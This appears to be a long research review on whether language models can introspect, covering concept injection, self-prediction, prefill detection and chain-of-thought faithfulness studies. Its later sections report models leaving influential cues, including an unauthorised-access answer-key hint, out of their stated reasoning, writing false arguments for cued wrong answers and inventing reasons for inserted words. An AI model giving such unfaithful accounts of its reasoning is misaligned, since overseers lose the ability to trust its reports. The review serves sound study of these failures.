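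The researchers then tried to affect detection and naming separately. In the standard set-up, the model appears to acknowledge the instructions with "Ok." before the question. When the researchers replaced "Ok." with the concept word, such as "Bread.", so that the model seemed to have said it unprompted, naming improved more than detection at every layer. In another test, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen still detected the injection about as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the vector had been injected into the later layers. Correct names also came later in the replies than wrong ones, which typically appeared around the twelfth word. The model seems to detect a disturbance first and identify the concept later, if the vector keeps influencing its choice of words.

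Some of the "yes" replies may not reflect detection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection. The researchers focused on settings where this happened less, but even at one of these, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt like it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of its coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias toward saying yes doesn't explain all of its reports, but the raw detection rate overstates its ability to detect injections.

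### Why "no" is the default

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Google's open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They looked for features, which are directions in the activations that respond to particular patterns. In the later layers, they found "gate" features that push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates a very large number of weaker features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a shift in a different direction. Together, these suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

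To test this, the researchers reset the most influential gates to the values they have when there is no injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The researchers also started the model's reply with a sentence saying that it had detected a thought, and let the model fill in the concept. It named the right concept 58% of the time normally and 46% after the reset. Most of the information about the concept therefore survived even though the model now rarely reported an injection, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from naming.

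The gates develop mainly during the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and about as often with one, so its claims didn't show whether a thought had been injected. The developers of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, have published versions from each stage of its training. Its false alarms disappeared only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other.

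The same training may make models too ready to say "no". Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts the same way they learn to refuse requests. When they removed the refusal direction from Gemma's activations, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect without changing the model. When their models wrongly said "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, and later layers then lowered it.

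If someone asks the model in the 221 case whether it had an answer before it began dividing, a denial might come from a trained habit of disclaiming inner states. The denial would then be weak evidence that the model had no access to the early answer, and even weaker evidence that there was no early answer.

### Whether an alarm counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that accurate detection is not enough for introspection in the strong sense. They also require privileged access and second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a second-order representation.

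Some well-known results fail the test of privileged access. In one type of experiment, a model reads sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each labeled according to the model's own activations, and then has to label new sentences. Earlier researchers took success as a sign that the model was monitoring its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any layer has processed them. These classifiers matched or outperformed the model. When the researchers used labels based on a direction in the activations that had no systematic connection to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

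A related experiment used prompts that contradicted what a model knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels the strength of its belief in "Paris" fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

Concept injection doesn't have this problem, because the text is the same with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are always true together, so a correct "yes" could mean either. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and wants to relate everything to it, but the researchers don't alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's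 basic result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The models still failed when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama tended to report an injection whatever had happened, and Qwen tended to report nothing.

These results show that the two models' reports don't specifically track injections, but they are weaker evidence against self-monitoring in general. Telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi probably does put it in an unusual internal state, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a real self-monitor might notice such a state without knowing where it came from. They also couldn't run the test on Claude. Lindsey's own experiments include a partial comparison, in which Claude models read a sentence while he injected an unrelated word. They could often both name the word when he asked what they were thinking about and copy the sentence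 exactly, so they weren't just mistaking the injection for text. But naming the word may again be a direct effect of the injection.

The deeper objection is that a report can be accurate without second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would often be accurate and would depend on the activations through an internal route, but the rule would not represent the activations as states of the system. Better evidence would be a state that the model also uses in other ways, such as to hedge an answer when there is reason to doubt it.

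Zou and colleagues hold that noticing an internal change counts as introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, so they don't treat anomaly detection as an alternative to introspection. Their task also requires more than detecting that something has changed, because the model must identify which of ten places was altered. The three models they tested chose the right place 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't responding merely to the size of the disturbance.

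Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that locating a disturbance may still be quite easy. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and compared how often the model and a probe identified the right sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model was at chance (11%). In the finished base model, the probe reached 99% and the model 90%. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, a probe found the sentence 37% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that the architecture carries forward without training, and the model later learns to report it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on such a task needn't mean that the model has wider access to its own processing.

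Rubin and colleagues found that an OLMo base model could locate an injection, while Macar and colleagues found that base models couldn't detect one. This may be because Rubin and colleagues' model only had to pick a sentence, so it didn't need to answer "no" reliably, which base models can't do. The result also depended heavily on where the researchers made the injection. When they moved it from the first layer to the seventh, the finished model's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%.

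### When the information never reaches the report

Several studies from 2026 found no usable reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal processing of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Across more than 11,000 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers were no better than guessing (AUC 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance). A probe could detect the alteration from the same activations with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. A model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes scored almost perfectly, which shows that the test could detect accurate reports.

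One of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower after an alteration (AUC 0.647). The answers alone would not have shown that the model had any information about the alteration.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports a similar gap for internal states that represent pain. Researchers injected states that changed a model's behaviour and that a probe could still read at the point where the answer forms. Models could learn to name these states perfectly, but without that training, their reports exceeded those in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

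These negative results don't directly contradict the positive ones, since Ferrara's models were much smaller than Lederman and Mahowald's, and the alterations were different. But size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families with measures designed to avoid a bias towards "yes". Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters detected injections reliably better than chance, and the ability generally grew with size. Whether a small model seems to introspect evidently depends a good deal on what researchers alter and how they ask.

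### Predicting one's own behaviour

Researchers can also test self-reports without injections, by having models predict their own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical questions. For example, a model had to say whether the next number it would write in a sequence was even, or give the second letter of the word it would produce. It couldn't write anything out before it answered. Models were poor at this until the researchers trained them on examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task from 33% to 49%.

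The researchers trained two models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict what the first would do. If prediction depended only on the examples, neither should have had a consistent advantage. But each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions about itself changed to match, without new examples of self-prediction. The advantage was limited to short outputs, and models did badly at predicting something about a story they would write.

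Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may succeed by self-simulation. A model asked whether its next number would be even could work out the number internally and check whether it is even. This gives it information about itself that another model lacks, but as Singh and colleagues point out, the model doesn't need to represent any of its own states to do this. The model only has to answer the original question and perform one more step.

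Self-simulation is especially unhelpful for determining whether an answer came before the reasoning. A model that worked out again whether 221 is prime would correctly answer "no" whether its original "no" came before it tried any divisions or only after it found that 13 × 17 = 221.

Outperforming one particular outsider is also a fairly weak test. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They compare meeting a looser definition to being shown a thermometer reading taken while you slept. You can correctly say that you have a fever, and your body temperature caused the reading, but you learned about the fever in the same way as anyone else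 in the room.

They applied this standard to reports of sampling temperature, which earlier work had treated as a success. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote sentences at high and low temperatures, then judged which setting had produced their own sentences and those of the other models. The models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and accuracy was no better than chance in either case. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a separate study of linguistic knowledge with a similar result. Models' judgments of whether a sentence was grammatical matched the probabilities they assigned to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

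Binder and colleagues' result may not meet a strict reading of this definition. An outsider could ask the model the original question and read the second letter of its reply, which takes about as much computation as asking the model to predict that letter. Song and colleagues still cite the result as evidence of privileged access in larger models. In a wider review of the literature, Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

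Newer models have shown an advantage without special training. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, introduced a benchmark called Introspect-Bench, which includes predicting a later word of one's own reply and working out which version of a question led to it. On average, models did better at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them. One task comes close to the subject of early answers. The researchers gave a model an ethical dilemma with two options and recorded how often it chose each after reasoning in writing. They then asked it to predict that choice without writing any reasoning, and separately asked for its immediate answer to the dilemma. To compare these, they used a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another, p:

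D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p is how often the model chose each option x after reasoning, and q is either its prediction or its immediate answer. A smaller value means a closer match. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the eventual choice than the immediate answer. So a model may have two "answers" before it starts to reason, one it would give immediately and one it expects to reach. A report that it "already had the answer" could refer to either.

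Naphade and colleagues take the result as proof that the model has access to its own long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3 32B suggests another explanation. Asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they speculate that this led to a more careful assessment, much as written reasoning would. If so, the model may have predicted its later choice better because it assessed the dilemma more carefully, without using any knowledge of itself.

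### From detecting a state to dating an answer

Even if the most favourable reading of the injection experiments is right, and models do sometimes recognise that something unusual is going on inside them, this ability would be of limited use in the 221 case. Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether an internal state fits the rest of the context. A model can notice a thought about bread in a conversation about injected thoughts because it doesn't belong there. But an early "no" fits a question about whether 221 is prime, so a mechanism that detects misfits would miss it.

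The mechanism may also extend to ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that the components responsible for detecting anomalies were also responsible for reports about signals that arise in a model's own processing. But researchers had trained the models to report these signals. The paper also addresses causal bypass, a failure of grounding in which a model relies on something that usually accompanies the state it describes rather than on the state itself. Training the models on cases where researchers had deliberately changed the signal reduced the problem.

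Reports about whether the answer or the reasoning came first are particularly easy to get right by guessing. Models often form answers early on questions they can answer from memory, so a model that said "I already knew" whenever a question seemed easy would often be right, even if it had no information about when its answer formed.

The location experiments come closest to testing whether a model can report the order of its internal events. A language model processes text from beginning to end, so a model that can identify which of ten tokens someone altered can, in a limited way, report when something happened inside it. But an injection is a single strong disturbance at a known place (in Rubin and colleagues' main experiment, the vector was four times as large as a typical token's activations), while an answer may build up over many tokens, with no single moment that stands out. The location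 tasks also don't require the model to identify the disturbance's content. To report truthfully that it had settled on "no" before it began dividing, a model would have to connect the time of an internal event with its content, and the models Lederman and Mahowald tested often couldn't identify the content of a thought even while it was still present.

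## Whether a model can look back at an earlier decision

Suppose a model has written out divisions of 221 and given an answer, and someone then asks whether it had settled on "no" before it started dividing. To answer correctly other than by luck, the model needs a way to find out whether it had already decided. It might look up what it computed at the time, or work out now what it would have computed then. These abilities differ but usually give the same result in a language model, so researchers have had to interfere with models to tell them apart.

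### What survives of an early answer

Later tokens can't change the activations at earlier positions, but they can still read from them. In each layer, every position produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The key affects how much attention later positions pay to this one, and the value is the information they receive from it. A later position t produces a third list, a query, and collects a weighted mixture of the values so far:

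output_t = Σ_(s≤t) a_ts v_s, with a_ts proportional to exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

Here q_t is the query, k_s and v_s are the key and value at position s, and d is the length of the key. The software normally caches the keys and values. If a "no" formed at the end of the question about 221, the cache may still hold a trace of it when the follow-up question arrives, and the model can retrieve that trace.

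The order of the layers limits how the model can use that trace. Attention in a given layer reads only what earlier positions had computed by that layer. If the "no" first formed three-quarters of the way through the network, only the last quarter of the layers at a later position can read it, which leaves few layers for any further step, such as working out when the "no" appeared.

The cache only saves time. If the software deleted it and ran the model over the same text again, it would get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that the text so far fixes the model's state. In symbols:

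state_t = f(x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

The x's are the tokens so far, and f is the model, whose parameters don't change during a conversation. The only random step is picking each token, so two runs with the same text are in the same state. If the model has already reached "no" by the end of the question about 221, it has done so in every run that starts with the same prompt. Retrieving that "no" must therefore give the same result as repeating the calculation on the question alone.

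A model that solves a problem again after writing out its reasoning can get a different answer from its first one. Suppose a model first took 221 for a prime, then changed its mind when it found that 221 is 13 × 17. Its earlier activations would still favour "prime", while a fresh attempt would give "not prime". If the model correctly reported its first guess, it would be doing more than solving the problem again. But it might only be estimating how 221 looks at first glance, which someone with no access to its activations could also do.

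The same reasoning limits the ideal test of a model's report about whether its answer or its reasoning came first. That test needs two runs with the same text in which the model settles on its answer at different times. A single model can't produce such a pair by itself, because identical text means identical states throughout, so an experimenter has to create the difference by altering the activations.

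### When the chat format deletes the reasoning

All of this assumes that the model receives everything it wrote earlier along with the follow-up question, but many chat systems leave out its earlier reasoning. In the example conversation in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the system keeps the user's messages and the model's replies from one step to the next but discards the reasoning. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the system also drops reasoning from earlier turns unless the model used a tool, in which case the developer has to send the reasoning back.

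According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's older models, including every Haiku model up to Haiku 4.5, lose their earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message. Opus models from 4.5 and Sonnet models from 4.6 keep it by default. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also tells developers to include Kimi K3's reasoning when they send its earlier messages back to it.

In the 221 case, deleting the reasoning doesn't change the activations at the question, because the question comes first. If a "no" formed there, it is still available, but the divisions are gone, so the model can't compare when the two occurred. Anything it says about the divisions is a reconstruction. If the "no" formed only at the marker that opens the reasoning, a point similar to where Cox and colleagues placed their probes, deleting the reasoning would remove it too.

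Even when the system keeps the reasoning, the user and the model may not have the same text. Anthropic shows users at most a summary of the reasoning. A different model writes this summary, and the model that did the reasoning never sees it, so a user who asks about a particular line may be asking about words the model didn't write.

A conversation can also pass from one model to another. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the example of a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, which can't read the first model's reasoning and so answers without it. Opus 5.5 would compute its own activations for the question about 221, but it couldn't determine from them with certainty when Fable 5.1 had reached an answer. Anyone who tests a model with follow-up questions therefore has to check which model receives them and with what text.

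### The secret choice

Shkolnikov used a guessing game to show how easily an invented report can pass for a memory. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, saw ten options numbered 0 to 9, each with a two-digit value. The instruction was "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." Shkolnikov's program, rather than the models, supplied the "DONE" reply and then the answers to five yes-or-no questions about the secret option. At six points, from before the first question to the end of the game, the program made a separate copy of the conversation and asked which option the model had chosen.

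The models' answers were spread across all ten options. But because every run had reached the question with the same text, and so in the same state, no run could have already contained a choice of its own. Shkolnikov makes the point clearer with a variant in which the system always takes the most probable token until the final question, where it picks at random. One run may then name 3 and another 7, although the two were identical until the system picked the number.

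For comparison, Shkolnikov added a sentence to the prompt telling each model that its secret choice was index 8. The models assigned that option about 99.9% of the answer probability. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. In another version, the program let the model pick an option at random and wrote the pick into the conversation. The model's later answers matched that pick in about 99% of cases.

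The comparison also offers another explanation for an earlier finding. Luo and colleagues asked models about a secret choice at several points in a game and found that the answers changed. They took this as a sign that the models' internal beliefs were unstable. In Shkolnikov's version, the answers changed in a similar way when there was no choice to remember, and almost never when there was one, so changing answers don't necessarily mean that a belief changed.

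Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. The explanations fitted whichever option was already in the text. When the prompt also supplied a reason, such as that the option was even-numbered, the models gave that reason. A model can thus give a fitting reason for a choice it made at random, and nothing in the explanation shows that the reason was invented.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for an error made by a person interpreting a model, who treats a later report of a choice, or a later explanation of it, as evidence that the choice or the reason existed earlier. Shkolnikov also defines three other errors of interpretation, which concern deception.

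The program wrote "DONE" for these models, so they had no chance to make a secret choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models are unable to hold one. A reasoning model could pick a number in its hidden reasoning, and the choice would be specific to that run. If the chat format deleted the reasoning before the next message, the choice would be lost, and the model might name a new number with no sign that anything was missing. The 99.9% figure also doesn't show that models can look back at a decision held only in their activations, because the choice was in the prompt, where any reader could have found it.

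The question about 221 has a correct answer, unlike the choice of a secret number, where nothing favoured one of the ten options strongly enough for the models to keep naming it. The model's state at the end of the question about 221 can therefore hold a "no" in every run, and a researcher can check for it with a probe. The model's later statement that it had a "no" is still weak evidence, because the follow-up question puts the model into a new state, which may produce the statement whether or not the early "no" existed.

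### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey found a way to change what a model had computed earlier without changing the text. He gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked for the word that came to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it (a "prefill"). He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

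A model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" is an unlikely response to it, or by consulting the prediction it had formed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey took the vector for "bread" from his concept-injection experiments and added it to the activations at the words of the sentence, before the inserted reply. He did not change the text. If the model judged only from the text, it should still have called the word an accident.

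Lindsey repeated this with 50 sentence-word pairs, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often with the matching vector in place. To check that this effect depended on the match and didn't come from the disturbance itself, Lindsey also tried injecting the vector for a random other word. In a second comparison, he injected the matching vector only after the inserted reply, at the words "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" This didn't reduce the disavowals, so the concept had to be present before the word for the model to accept the word as its own.

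The models also invented reasons. After the injection, Opus 4.1 said that it had meant to say "bread" and described how the sentence had led it there, then recognised that this explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. In another case, the model had a more plausible explanation and stated it confidently. Both explanations were false, since Lindsey had chosen the words at random. The claim "I meant to say it" did depend on an earlier state of the model, but it was still false because the model hadn't produced the word. The reason that followed had no basis in that earlier state.

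This is the closest anyone has come to testing a model's access to a prior intention. The text is the same with and without the injection, so rereading it can't explain the difference in the replies. The experiment also concerns the past, while in Lindsey's detection trials the models might only have noticed something unusual in their current state. Here he altered the model only at the sentence, and the model had to relate what was there to a later word. The injection made the model less likely to report that something was wrong, whereas simply detecting an unusual state would have made it more likely to.

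It is less clear that the model consulted an intention. The vector might have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that a sentence about a painting seemed related to bread. A model that worked out the word again from the sentence would then also arrive at "bread". Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that the injection hadn't overwritten the words, but it could still have altered their associations. He acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw text and consulting a finished intention. He made the vectors from moments when the model was about to talk about the word, so they plausibly resemble a plan to say it, which is some evidence that the model consulted an intention.

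The most effective layer was slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1. The layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, about two-thirds of the way through, had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that models introspect through several narrow mechanisms rather than one general faculty. He suggests that in this task, certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with the prediction stored at earlier positions. Such a check would help a model notice prefills in ordinary operation.

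Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. Lindsey compared the models using the layer and injection strength that worked best for each, which tends to exaggerate the differences from the baseline. He also used only one wording of the question.

Even on the most generous reading, the experiment covers only part of what a report about 221 would need. It concerns a single word, for which the model had given no reasons before it was asked. To answer Lindsey's question, the model only has to check whether the word matches what it had been about to say. In the 221 case, the early "no" and the final "no" match, but they would also match if the first had been only a guess and the divisions had determined the final answer. To say that the answer came before the reasons, the model would also have to detect two things that Lindsey's experiment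 didn't require: that the stored "no" belongs to a position before the divisions, and that the answer was already settled there.

### Topics settled before the first word

A model's plan can cover more than one word. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each. For every request, the assistant version's replies covered fewer topics than the base version's, and a larger share of them were about the most common one. The researchers conclude that the assistant version commits to a topic before it writes its first word.

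This is compatible with the guessing game. Given the same text, a model can have the same preference in every run, but it can't hold a choice that differs from run to run. The spread of answers in the guessing game suggests the models had no strong favourite among the ten options, whereas Llama often had a favourite food. But the counts alone don't show when the favourite formed, because a model that settled on a topic only while writing its first sentence could be just as predictable.

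For better evidence, Asvin G. and Lindsey interfered with the plan. They started the model's reply with a few words on a particular topic, such as "Haggis is", and measured how uncertain the model was about each later token. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the probability of token v, and a higher H means that the model spreads probability more widely across tokens. The same opening followed either the open request or a specific one, "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The assistant version was more uncertain after the open request in all eight domains, as expected if the opening conflicted with a different plan. The pattern was reversed in the base model, which counts against the explanation that an open request leaves more to be uncertain about.

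The effect is part of a more general one. Five assistant models each had lower entropy when reading their own replies than when reading replies from the other four. The researchers traced part of this to surprise, defined as −log p for a token to which the model had given probability p. When they pushed the activations towards states typical of surprising tokens, the model's entropy rose. Surprising tokens are rare in a model's own writing, so the lower entropy amounts to a kind of recognition, though it appears only in how confidently the model continues.

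Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether the model could report that its reply had been tampered with. They told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and asked it to answer the request, then examine its answer and judge whether this had happened. While the model did this, they replaced the cached keys and values at the user's message with those from the paired request. The reply itself didn't change, but when the model attended to the user's message, it received the activations for "Describe haggis" instead of those for "Think of a food".

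In all eight domains, a mismatched replacement could make the model report tampering when it had chosen its own topic, though not at every moment the researchers tried. In five domains where the model reliably detected a real prefill, a replacement that matched the inserted topic lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. This happened even when the researchers made the replacement only as the model began to examine its answer. The model therefore seems to look back at the user's message when the verdict is due, rather than store a verdict while it writes.

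Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as the model comparing the reply with an intention stored at the user's message. A simpler explanation is that the model could have detected that an answer about pizza didn't fit the request "Describe haggis", without using any stored intention. This is possible because the replacement carries over everything the model had computed about the other request, including what the request was. Lindsey's earlier experiment is less open to this explanation because he added a single concept and left the rest of the sentence in place.

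The researchers also checked whether the spoken verdict relied on surprise. They split the effect of the replacement into the part that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy and the part that didn't. The first part left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore use different internal states to react to a foreign opening and to report on it. If the same holds for early answers, showing that an early "no" shaped the divisions would be little evidence that the model could report it, and the model could report it correctly without drawing on the state that shaped them.

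In one example, the model's stated reason for a correct verdict was that its first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking for changes of style, so the explanation may simply have followed them. The replacement experiments indicate that the verdict depended heavily on the user's message, which the explanation didn't mention. Most of the tests on plans and verdicts used only Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. The researchers don't know how the effects carry over to long tasks in which a model's own words alternate with documents and tool output.

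### Telling one's own words from inserted ones

Newer models can sometimes detect inserted text even when researchers haven't altered their activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each in seven wordings, and kept for each model only the questions where its choice was the same in every wording. They then inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's reasoning, the first 25 words or so of its answer, or an earlier turn of the conversation, and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

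Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged unaltered text. Detection was best for inserted reasoning. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text, which works out to about 68% for inserted reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 4.5 still accepted about two-thirds of the inserted reasoning as its own, even though that reasoning argued against its usual preference.

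These figures are a lower limit, because the model had to answer without reasoning first. With the most favourable prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Warning models in advance also improved detection, but it made them more likely to misidentify their own text as inserted.

The researchers separately recorded whether the model resisted the inserted text by moving back towards its usual choice. This had little to do with whether the model detected the text. For Opus 4.5, the two came apart in about a third or more of the trials:

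| Where the text was inserted | Detected it but went along with it | Resisted it without detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Whether a model resisted inserted reasoning depended mostly on the content. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it. A model that returns to its usual choice may just be expressing a stable preference, without detecting that someone else wrote the text. Detection depended more on style. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and detection fell when the insertions imitated the model's own replies.

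Other clues were even more superficial. In transcripts of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in messages written by GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the messages, and removing the tags changed how often it disowned the messages.

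None of these clues requires access to an earlier state. A reader could notice a stray tag, or spot a change of style if they knew how Opus 4.5 usually writes. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they can't rule out that some of the detection drew on stored predictions, as in Lindsey's experiment. But accurate detection alone is poor evidence that it did. A model that correctly said a division in the 221 transcript wasn't its own might have done so because the notation looked unfamiliar.

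Models also rarely mention inserted text unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues told models only to continue a conversation in which one of their turns had been replaced, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected. But when asked directly about similar conversations, several models could tell replaced turns from original ones well above chance, and Opus 4.6 did best with an AUC of 0.80. A model's failure to mention inserted text is therefore little evidence that it can't recognise it. Outside researchers can no longer run some of these tests on the newest Claude models, because Anthropic has not let developers write the start of the model's reply since Claude 4.6.

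## What models say when asked how they reached an answer

A user who wants to know how a model reached an answer can read its reasoning or ask it, but either account can mislead. Suppose a user asks whether 221 is prime and adds that a mathematics professor believes it is, and the model answers "prime" because of that remark. Its reasoning may never mention the professor. If the user asks why it answered "prime", the model may deny that the remark mattered, give some other reason, or describe a method it didn't use, such as dividing 221 by every prime up to 13.

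These failures show different things about self-knowledge. A model can leave the professor out of its reasoning without saying anything false about itself, since nobody has asked what influenced it. If it denies the influence when asked, it says something false, but perhaps only because it has no information about the influence. A model that makes up a method seems to be describing how people usually solve such problems, regardless of how it reached its own answer.

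### Causes missing from the reasoning

To study what models omit from their stated reasoning, researchers usually add a cue to the prompt, which is a hint towards a particular answer. They ask the same question with and without the cue. If the model switches to the answer the cue suggests, they treat the cue as the cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing cues that could bias their answers. One cue was a set of worked examples in which they had reordered the options so that the answer was always (A). Cues towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations systematically left out the cue and often argued for the wrong answer. On another task, the models gave answers that matched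 social stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their cues included a Stanford professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When a cue had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

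The researchers trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also mention cues more often. Mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that cues pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

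Anthropic concludes that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes". The evidence doesn't show that they hide anything, since a model may omit a cue because it has no information about how the cue affected its answer. Anthropic also acknowledges that the models could answer these questions without writing out any reasoning. On harder problems, a model might have to write down whatever it relies on.

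Later results suggest that omission is less common in many other models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested. According to Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

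DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure that Anthropic had reported for the same model. Young suggests three reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. How researchers define acknowledgement makes a large difference even within Young's own data. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a statement that the professor believes something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other models decided the remaining cases. The two methods gave these results:

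| What the cue told the model | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

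The gap between the judge and the phrase search is widest for the professor cue. The judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the cue to reach its answer, whereas the phrase search counted any mention of it. A model could write that a professor favours option B, argue for B on other grounds, and pass only the phrase search. Its reasoning would mention the professor but still give a misleading impression of what decided the answer.

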